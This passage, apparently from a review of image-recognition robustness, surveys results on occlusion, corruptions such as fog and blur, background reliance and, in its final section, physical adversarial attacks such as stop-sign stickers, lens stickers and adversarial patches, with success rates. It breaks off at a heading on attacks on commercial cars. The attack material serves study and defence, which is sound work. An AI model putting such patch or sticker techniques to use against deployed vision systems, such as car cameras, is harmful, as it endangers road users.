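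Occlusion augmentation takes fewer resources. Developers alter the training images so that the model cannot rely on seeing the whole object. CutMix, for example, replaces a rectangle in one training image with a piece of another and adjusts the label in proportion to the area. Its benefit in IRUO depended on the kind of occluder. When zebra-patterned boxes covered more than half of the object, CutMix raised the score of ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, from 26.7% to 48.4%. With real occluders, it lowered the score from 49.6% to 48.0%. Also with real occluders, Mixup and CutMix changed level 2 accuracy by less than 2 points in all three networks tested with them.

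A developer who tested ResNeXt-50 only with zebra boxes would conclude that CutMix had almost doubled its accuracy under heavy occlusion. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they added a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that restores incomplete patterns, to the older convolutional network AlexNet. This raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind uniform masks, but on vehicles behind real objects the combination scored 46.0%, compared with 50.0% for a standard AlexNet.

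### Whether artificial occluders can replace real ones

Artificial occluders let researchers cover a known amount of any image. Kassaw and colleagues tested white, black, noisy and zebra-patterned boxes, as well as cut-out objects, and found that all five ranked the models much as real occluders did. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the rankings were random (p = 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for level 1). They conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones when comparing models.

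The test only partly supports this. It compared six rankings at once, five of them from artificial occluders, so it could reject randomness even if the real ranking had been quite different. At level 1, for example, the transformer ViT ranked eighth of 14 with real occluders but last with every artificial type. Someone choosing between ViT and VGG-16 by their results with black boxes would pick VGG-16 (70.7% against 36.7%), although ViT was better with real occluders (65.9% against 60.9%).

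Artificial occluders also poorly predict how much accuracy is lost with real ones. At level 2, Swin-B with Mixup scored between 73% and 79% with the five artificial types but 60% with real occluders. The artificially occluded images are level 0 pictures with occluders added, so part of this difference may again come from differences in the scenes.

### Fences, leaves and snow

The same amount of occlusion can reduce accuracy more or less depending on how the covered area is distributed. A fence or a bush leaves many small gaps, through which people can usually recognise what is behind. Kassaw and colleagues call this diffuse occlusion and imitated it with grey grids and lines. Swin-B came close to human accuracy with solid grey boxes, even at high levels of occlusion, but was clearly less accurate than people with grids and slanting lines. At the highest level, with 70% to 90% of the object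 covered, the researchers put the difference between boxes and lines at about 9 points.

In a further experiment, squares between 1 and 16 pixels wide covered a fixed share of the image. Relative to people, Swin-B did much worse with squares of up to 4 pixels than with squares of 8 or 16 pixels. Only five people took part in each of these experiments, with 50 images each, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

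The size of a transformer's patches may explain this. A fine chequerboard that covers half of the pixels hides part of every patch, whereas larger squares can leave whole patches untouched. Swin-B uses patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which is consistent with the square size at which the harm increased.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found a similar effect in models that learn from captioned images and can classify new pictures from the names of the classes alone. They covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey patterns, in steps from 0% to 100% of the image. In one model with 320 million parameters, which scored 81.0% on uncovered images, six vertical bars that covered about 80% of the picture lowered accuracy by 21.6 points. Thin grey streaks that imitated rain lowered it by 60.2 points at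 the same coverage. All the patterns had the same grey colour, so the difference must come from their shape and arrangement.

In these experiments, accuracy on visible objects did not always predict accuracy on occluded ones. A convolutional CLIP model and a transformer of similar size both scored 34.8% on uncovered images. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over all levels of coverage and divided it by its accuracy on uncovered images. By this measure, the convolutional model kept 38.2% of its accuracy under artificial snow, made of specks 1 to 3 pixels wide, while the transformer kept 60.0%. When a single grey area covered the picture from one side, the two were almost equal, at 72.2% and 74.8%.

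Like the robustness gap, this ratio can make a better model look worse. van Woerden and colleagues trained one of their transformers on a small set of labelled vehicle photographs, either by adjusting only the final layer or by adjusting the whole network. Multiplying the ratio by the original accuracy gives the average accuracy under snow:

| Training on vehicles | Uncovered images | Share kept under snow | Average accuracy under snow |
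|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

Both kinds of training made the model less robust as measured by the ratio. Training the whole network raised average accuracy considerably. Training the final layer left the average unchanged but lowered accuracy when snow covered 30% of the image, to 43.1% from the untrained model's 49.1%.

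Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. The researchers also credit better training data and methods, because the model PE-Core did better than CLIPA, which is similar in size. But PE-Core received images of 336 × 336 pixels and CLIPA only 224 × 224, so the higher resolution could explain some or all of the difference.

### Textured occluders and masking

Real occluders may add misleading evidence that grey patterns do not. Gijzen and colleagues found that textured occluders (vegetation and rubble) did extra damage, and the IRUO results suggest that this effect depends on the model. When zebra-patterned boxes replaced black ones at level 2, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 26.7% for ResNeXt-50 and from 74.8% to 35.9% for DeiT-B, but only from 78.5% to 76.2% for Swin-B.

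If the pattern itself is harmful, one remedy is to find the occluder and paint it grey before classification. Gijzen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. A program compares each part of the image with a store of unoccluded reference pictures, one for each type of car, and gives unfamiliar parts a high score.
2. It picks a threshold that separates high from low scores as clearly as possible and paints everything above it grey.
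3. The average score over the whole image serves as an estimate of how much is covered.
4. The system passes the image to one of several classifiers, each trained with a different maximum amount of grey.

The last step is important because grey areas themselves affect the output of a network that was not trained on them, as Jain and colleagues showed for black squares. The researchers also found that a classifier trained on images with up to a certain amount of grey did best on test images with about that amount.

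Their system's area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion was 23.7 points higher than that of a classifier trained on uncovered cars, and 18.5 points higher than that of one trained on cars behind vegetation. Training directly on vegetation therefore gained only about 5 points. Masking and the choice of classifier both contributed to their system's improvement.

The detection step becomes less reliable as occlusion increases. With 20% of the image covered, its AUROC for distinguishing vegetation pixels from unoccluded ones was 0.96. With 80% covered, it fell to 0.67 for vegetation and 0.58 for rubble, the latter not far above chance. The system is therefore most likely to paint over the wrong parts when a car is very heavily occluded. All the images came from one collection of car photographs with pasted occluders, so the study does not show how well the method would separate a pedestrian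 from a hedge in a street scene.

### Multimodal models and hidden parts

A model may name a half-hidden object correctly without noticing that part of it is hidden. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests this separate ability with 4,588 multiple-choice questions, put to 22 multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. The questions are about 1,365 photographs into which the researchers inserted an artificially generated object. The original photographs show exactly what that object covers.

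| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is object A partly behind object B? | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
| Reasoning about the complete object, such as counting a lorry's tyres | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |
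| Average | 62.2% | 89.6% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 22 models. Many others performed close to chance when judging whether an object was partly hidden. Most of them tended to classify objects as fully visible, and their errors in estimating the hidden share were more often underestimates. Their accuracy in choosing the right description averaged 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least 40% was.

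Liu and colleagues also compared three models with and without an extended reasoning step before the answer, and the step raised each model's average by about 5 points. Larger models did better only up to a point, with InternVL3 scoring 51.2% at 38 billion parameters and 51.0% at 78 billion. The human baseline comes from three volunteers who each answered 500 questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not cover current models.

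The 27-point gap is consistent with the small human lead in IRUO because the tasks differ. Naming a parrot requires only enough visible evidence to rule out the other classes, while counting the tyres of a half-hidden lorry requires inferring what the hidden half looks like. A car's planner may also need to infer what is hidden, for example to judge how far a partly hidden vehicle extends into the road.

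### Robot arms that cannot see their target

For a robot, the consequence of occlusion is a failed action rather than a wrong label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, studied programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In a simulator, they placed an extra object on the line between the camera and something the robot needed to see. They kept a scene only if a recorded demonstration of the task still succeeded in it, which left 2,000 scenes. With only the main camera, the success rates were as follows:

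| Program | Original scenes | Occluded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 48% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 41% |
| π-0.5 | 90% | 41% |
| π-0 | 89% | 49% |
| UniVLA | 88% | 57% |

UniVLA was the least successful of the five programs on the original, unoccluded scenes and the most successful on the occluded ones. Someone who chose by the standard benchmark would therefore have picked a worse program for cluttered scenes.

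Success also depended on what was hidden. When the extra object hid the place where something had to go, the programs succeeded in 67% to 82% of scenes. When it hid the object they had to pick up, they succeeded in 29% to 48%, probably because a grasp needs a more exact position than a release. When both were hidden, they succeeded in 10% to 28%.

Adding a camera on the robot's wrist recovered much of the loss. It raised success rates by 2 to 8 percentage points in the original scenes and by 22 to 46 points in the occluded ones, which also suggests that most of the failures came from missing information rather than the extra obstacle. Li and colleagues then trained a model to generate the wrist camera's view from the main image and use both images to control the robot. It succeeded in 65% of the occluded scenes, compared with 74% when it received the real wrist image. The generated view can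 only reflect what the model has learned to expect, and the researchers warn that it may be wrong when very little of the target is visible.

These tests are severe, and in one of the four groups of tasks even the "light" category includes scenes with almost 60% of the target hidden. The replayed demonstrations prove that the robot could still carry out the task, but not that the main camera showed enough to work out how. Without testing a human operator who sees only the same image, nobody can say how much of the loss a better program could avoid.

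### Correct answers without the object

A high score under occlusion does not always show that a model recognises hidden objects. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The study randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language part of the model. Accuracy fell by only about 3% for two models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

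This understates how much of the image the models need, because earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still carry some of what was deleted. The answers did depend on the image, since accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers removed it altogether.

They then took questions whose correct answer was yes and blacked out the relevant object in the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 96% of these questions before the change and 90% after it. The outline of the blacked-out area may have revealed the answer. A black rectangle over the object and its immediate surroundings removes this clue, and the model still answered yes to 74%. Molmo-7B depended more on the object. It answered yes to 94% of the questions with the original pictures, 67% when only the object was blacked out, and 46% with the rectangle.

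The best evidence that models infer objects from their surroundings comes from pictures in which researchers replaced the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer to whether it was present became no. The six models tested still answered yes to between 27% and 63% of the questions. A baseball field may be enough for a model to report a glove, and an occlusion test that hides objects only in their usual surroundings would not reveal this shortcut.

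Giving the models an explicit "unknown" option did little to expose the problem. With 75% of the picture blacked out, none of the seven models chose it for more than 9% of the questions. Under heavy noise, two models chose it for about 80% of the questions, while most of the others hardly used it.

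## Controlled tests of lighting, weather and background

Fog, poor light or an unfamiliar setting can change a model's answer even when the whole object is in view. Researchers test these effects in a similar way to occlusion, by altering the image quality or background of labelled photographs and counting the additional errors.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

For several years the standard test of how well models handle degraded images was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains copies of ImageNet photographs, each altered by one of 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness and contrast. Each corruption is applied at five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered copies.

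Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five severities, then for each corruption

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for AlexNet)

ResNet-50 made 66 errors in fog for every 100 that AlexNet made, so its corruption error for fog was 66%. It was 57% for brightness and 89% for blur that imitates frosted glass. The mean corruption error, which is the average of all 15 results, was 76.7%.

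The 76.7% figure means that ResNet-50 made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted images, not that it misclassified 76.7% of them. On ordinary photographs it made 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption reduced its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much each network's error rate rose under corruption, and by that measure ResNet had hardly improved on AlexNet. Like the robustness gap, this measure can mislead a buyer, because ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet under all 15 corruptions.

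Small differences between published ImageNet-C scores may mean little. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that different studies have prepared the images in slightly different ways.

### Why the old corruptions became familiar

ImageNet-C tested unfamiliar conditions as long as models learned only from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many newer models learn from web collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these collections already include ImageNet-C's corruptions. They easily found similar pictures by searching LAION for the corruptions' names and related terms. They also used image features from a CLIP network to measure the distance between collections. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their own new test set, LAION-C.

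A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with blur and fog rather than an ability to cope with new conditions. The distances don't show how much familiarity raises the score, but removing the look-alike images from the training set would. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) did this for other test sets, which did not cover blur or fog. CLIP lost 11% of its accuracy on sketches and 6% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions, so familiarity explained only a small part of its success on those sets.

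### Six new distortions

Li and colleagues designed six image distortions that rarely occur on the web. They applied each one at five levels to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. Nineteen students each classified 600 images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons.

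| Distortion | Change to the picture | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Short strokes of colour replace the detail | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Sections slide sideways and the colours separate | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
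| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares cover it | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 pieces of other photographs cover it | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The study gives results by distortion for 18 models. The highest scorers among them were within 5 percentage points of the best person on the first three distortions and led by 18 to 41 points on the other three.

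Each participant worked on two distortions, so only about six people saw each one, and the best person's score has a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the small differences on the first three distortions, but not the large leads on the others. However, comparing the best of many models with the best of about six people favours the models. Over all six distortions, a ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% and the average person 47.0%. EVA-G, a large transformer, had the highest average, 67.5%.

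The lead on stickers and geometric shapes is surprising, because these cover between 62% and 93% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that it may come from masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image. But this method does not guarantee success with every occluder. The larger BEiT v2 model was also trained this way and scored 43.8% on stickers, but it scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, below the ResNet-50's 21.2%.

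The other suggestion is that models use scraps of background that remain visible between the stickers. This would help to explain why people and models made different mistakes. The study measures their agreement with

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, they will agree on 52% of the pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 64%, κ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. The values for models and people did not exceed about 0.45, and 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures. People who check a model's answers may therefore be able to correct some of its errors even if they are no more accurate overall.

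### What the fine-tuning check proves

So much of the object is covered in the hardest images that they might not contain enough information for anyone to classify them. To test this, Li and colleagues took one of their trained models, a large transformer, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
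|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted images evidently still contain enough information to predict the class in most cases. That information does not have to come from the object, because the photographs also show its original setting. Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relies on features that people would not use.

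The check also doesn't show that a model could do this well on distortions it has never seen, which is the harder problem for a car in unexpected conditions. One model without this fine-tuning scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, slightly more than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned scores are therefore not a strict upper bound for ordinary models, although Li and colleagues treat them as one.

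### Why people lead in some tests and models in others

These results seem to contradict the occlusion tests, in which people usually did better than the models, although in IRUO they did only slightly better than the best model.

The age of the models explains some of the difference. People did much better than networks such as VGG16 on vehicles behind pasted objects, and older networks were also well behind people on LAION-C. The two results are compatible if models have improved since.

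The conditions of LAION-C also favoured the models. With 16 broad classes, a participant or model only has to recognise a bird, not its species, and a patch of sea between the stickers may be enough to suggest a boat or a fish. People had 2.5 seconds to look and might have recognised more pictures with longer, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The time limit makes the comparison more relevant to drivers, who often have to react within seconds, than to radiologists, who can study a scan for minutes.

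People also have no experience of luminance checkerboards, but they regularly see objects behind fences and leaves. In IRUO, people clearly outperformed the transformer on images occluded by fence-like grids and lines. An artificial distortion can therefore reverse the ranking of people and models, but the result is weak evidence of how they would compare under the occluders and weather on a real road.

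As in the questions about hidden parts, people outperform models most when the task goes beyond naming an object. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting faces and regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six multimodal models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the problems. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people scored between 79% and 87%, depending on the number of labels in the picture, and GPT-5 scored between 24% and 38%. Both tests require inspecting the image in detail, though neither involves occlusion.

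### Swapping the background

Changing a background is harder than adding fog, because researchers have to cut out the object, and the cut leaves visible traces. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) controls for these traces in its dataset, ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. A program separates each object from its surroundings, and the researchers paste it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have similar cutting marks, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background.

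A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. In the same-class control, accuracy fell by about 14 points even though the new background suited the object. The mismatch between object and background accounted for only 6 points of the 20-point total loss.

This gap was 6 to 14 points for the five networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for the five trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. In a preliminary check, neither the number of training images nor ImageNet's finer division into classes seemed to be responsible.

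Some backgrounds are more harmful than the averages show. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

### Camera traps at new sites

Pasted objects lack natural light and shadow, so tests with unedited photographs are a useful check. Camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals, are well suited to this because each camera records the same background again and again. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a convolutional network on images from ten sites in the American Southwest. They then tested it on further images from those sites and on images from nine new sites in the same region, with 15 classes of animals. Its error rates were as follows:

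| Input | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping, which removes most of the background, more than halved the error rate in both columns. But the network still made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at known ones, so the background was not the only problem. The sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The mix of species is a less likely cause, since it was similar overall in the two groups of sites.

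The known-site figures may be too low for a camera that stays in use for years. Beery and colleagues took training and test images from alternate days because splitting the images at a single date made the task harder. Vegetation and animal populations had changed with the seasons, so the images drifted even though nobody had moved the camera.

### Background reliance in newer models

Models trained on web data have seen more varied combinations of objects and backgrounds, but they still do worse when the combination is unusual. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including CLIP, with backgrounds of graded unfamiliarity. The procedure had three steps:

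1. The researchers erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and filled in the gaps.
2. They calculated how closely every two classes are related. An image classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and they treated classes with similar lists as related. They averaged the result over ten classifiers.
3. They pasted other objects into the scenes, from classes closely related to the original object to classes with little in common with it.

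Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, between the most and least related combinations of object and background. With the object erased, six representative models still named it correctly from the background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

The decline in accuracy depends on how the relatedness of object and background is measured. It appeared with distances taken from several kinds of image model, but distances based on word meanings gave different curves. On some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy even rose as the object became less related. A developer therefore cannot assume that the model will fail on the combinations that seem odd to people.

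In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found a larger loss of accuracy in CLIP but attributed less of it to the background. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of setting, such as a beach or a kitchen. The accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

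To find the cause of the errors, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of each image and blocked the model's attention to one group at a time. They traced each wrong answer to the groups whose removal weakened it most. By this method, only 15.6% of the errors came mainly from the background, while 43.7% were confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. The model misclassified 47.8% of the edited images, so background errors occurred on about 7.5% of those images, less than a third of the loss in accuracy.

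The rest of the loss has several possible causes. The editing may have altered the objects, and the study has no equivalent of ImageNet-9's same-class control. The method could also miss some effects of the background. If a model labels a jaguar on a savannah a "cheetah", the spotted coat may provide most of the support for the wrong answer, even though the model would have answered correctly without the savannah. Bersch and colleagues found a possible sign of such competition between cues in an ordinary transformer, which made some errors even though many image patches favoured the correct object.

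Agarwal and colleagues make the same objection to CounterAnimal, a collection of unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon settings. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easier pictures and 46.6% of the harder ones, but the share of errors due to the background was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also concludes that backgrounds alone cannot explain the gap. The pictures also differ in pose, size and other respects.

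Object size also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues changed the object's scale, the same CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the background's share of the errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. A distant pedestrian may be hard to recognize for the same reason, since they fill few pixels and the street fills most of the image.

### Multimodal models in unusual settings

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured how much multimodal models rely on background, without editing any pictures. For each type of object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then sorted the photographs by how clearly they showed these cues, and the researchers asked the models whether the object was present. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in everyday photographs 88.0% of the time when the cue was there and 67.6% when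 it was not. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses. It also reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

These gaps overstate the typical effect, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest gap for each type of object. Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as the object being small.

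In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept the pictures the same and changed the questions. For a picture of a baseball field with both a bat and a vehicle, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle. For a rural scene with a cow but no truck or sheep, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep. On 50 such pairs, GPT-5's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and falsely reported objects, fell from 100 to 60.8. Its score on the full 2,000-question benchmark was 78.6.

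The vehicle may have been smaller or less distinct than the bat, although the researchers conclude from the identical pictures that the visual difficulty was the same. In the full benchmark, the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of the objects in each picture, so size rather than context may have caused some of the errors.

### Which remedies helped

**Larger models and more varied data** reduce errors on changed backgrounds, but not all models benefit equally. The last column of this table multiplies each model's error rate in the study by Agarwal and colleagues by the share of errors due to the background:

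| Model and training data | Accuracy on changed backgrounds | Errors due to background | Background errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 |
| ViT-H, DFN-5B, higher resolution | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3 |

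Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the third column that size alone does not solve background reliance, but that carefully selected data such as DataComp-1B reduces it. The three ViT-L/14 models, which differ mainly in their training data, support the second claim only weakly, since their shares differ by 1.4 points. Large models do better in the last column, where the ViT-H model makes fewer background errors in total than the small CLIP model. SigLIP 2 is an exception, because it has high accuracy but makes the most background errors in the table.

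The original CLIP relied on backgrounds even though it was trained on 400 million captioned images. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land.

Augmentation works well for conditions that developers can foresee. Fine-tuning on the LAION-C distortions greatly improved accuracy on those distortions, but the benefit may not extend to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. A carmaker can add fog and darkness to its training images, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will work despite an unforeseen camera fault.

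**Group-balanced training** gives rare combinations, such as cows on beaches, as much weight as common ones. Xiao and colleagues tested a related method that gives every training object a random background. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original pictures. Some loss is expected because the background of an ordinary photograph often helps identify the object.

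Balancing requires the training set to have at least a few examples of the rare combinations of species and background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a test whose training set has none. One species might appear only on snow and a similar one only on grass, while the test set consists mainly of the reverse combinations. No weighting of the training images can separate species from background in this case, so the developers must create new images or start from a model that already largely ignores backgrounds.

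Hosseini and colleagues asked multimodal models to reason first and even told them about the misleading cue, but this prompting did little to improve the results. Further training worked better in *ORIC*, where 600 examples of unexpected or missing objects improved one model's results on that benchmark and two others.

Local data can help when a system moves to a new place. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes a detector that finds animals of any species, followed by a classifier trained on a small set of labelled images from the new region. Biologists still have to label those images, and may have to label more when the seasons change.

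## Attack experiments: occlusion chosen to make a model fail

An attacker can look for a model's weak spots, whereas leaves and camera faults affect it at random. In an attack experiment, researchers search for an occlusion that makes a model fail, as an attacker would, and count how often they succeed. The success rate depends heavily on what they let the attacker control and know.

### The worst case as an objective

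Suppose that x is an image, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker chooses a region r, up to some maximum size, and a pattern p to fill it. The attacker's aim is to reach

worst-case loss = max over r and p of Eₜ[ L( f(t(x, r, p)), y ) ]

In this formula, t is the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light, and t(x, r, p) is the camera's picture of the altered scene. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. E is an average over viewing conditions, because someone who puts a sticker on a sign cannot control where a car will be when its camera sees the sign.

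With natural occlusion, r and p are also random, so the average is taken over them too. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so the worst case is at least as bad as the average case, but only experiments can show how much worse it is.

An attacker who can choose only the position of a plain occluder, such as a piece of grey tape, can hide the most important evidence. One who also chooses the pattern can make an adversarial patch, which adds evidence for a wrong class and may work even when placed in the background. Light can change an image without covering anything. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that used shadows and infrared laser reflections against sign recognition. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker on the camera lens, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the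 objects in the scene. A limit on the size of a single altered region describes these attacks poorly, since a shadow or a lens sticker can affect much of the image.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which changes increase the loss. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the patch on a different, public model and hopes it also works on the target. Transfer attacks are more realistic for cars because manufacturers do not publish their models.

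### From stop-sign stickers to a general attack

In an early and much-cited physical test, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier return a particular wrong answer (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The attack succeeded in 100% of the images taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

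Within months of the sticker attack, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that the stickers that fooled the classifier did not fool standard detectors, which also have to find the sign in the scene. A later version of the attack targeted detectors directly, and Wang and colleagues give its published success rate as 63.5%.

Stickers on signs are only one kind of physical attack. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the rectangular occlusion attack as a general model. The attacker may place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern, and any wrong answer counts as a success. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an abstraction. Real occluders need not be rectangular, and an attacker usually cannot put them anywhere they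 like. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) later tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, where it reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 93.1% to 32.9%.

### Where a patch does the most harm

To measure the effect of position separately from that of pattern, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, kept the patterns fixed. They took ten ready-made patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a public dataset, and pasted them into ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs on a grid of 12,544 positions. The resulting dataset, PatchMap, records how a standard ResNet-50 classified the altered pictures. The table shows how often two of the patches changed an answer that had been correct:

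| Patch and size in pixels | Random position | Position over the object | Worst position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 × 50 | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Plate", 25 × 25 | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| "Electric guitar", 50 × 50 | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| "Electric guitar", 25 × 25 | 19% | 22% | 82% |

For the third column, a separate program located the object, so the attacker needed no access to ResNet-50. With the large "plate" patch, this raised the success rate by 7 points over a random position. An attacker who could try every position on the model would gain 45 points. Attackers therefore need access to the model, or to a good copy of it, to achieve most of the gain between the average and the worst case.

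In Kimhi and colleagues' example pictures, the most harmful patch positions were mostly on the object, though many positions on the object were less harmful. They did not repeat the test with a plain grey square, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the harm came from hiding evidence and how much came from the patch's pattern. Even a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, changed the model's answer at some position in about 70% of the images.

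The worst-case figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with a printed sticker. A sticker on a real object has to work from many viewpoints without being moved, but the researchers chose the worst position separately for each photograph, to within two pixels, and did not vary the distance or light (in the formula, they maximised over r without averaging over t).

It is also unclear how exhaustive PatchMap is. Its design allows about 19 billion patch placements, but Kimhi and colleagues report only 110 million model runs, or 0.6% as many. They attribute the difference to processing images in batches and leaving out positions where the patch would extend beyond the frame. But the frame limit excludes less than half of the positions even for the largest patch, and batching would not explain why they describe the published dataset as containing about 100 million predictions.

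### Published attacks on commercial cars

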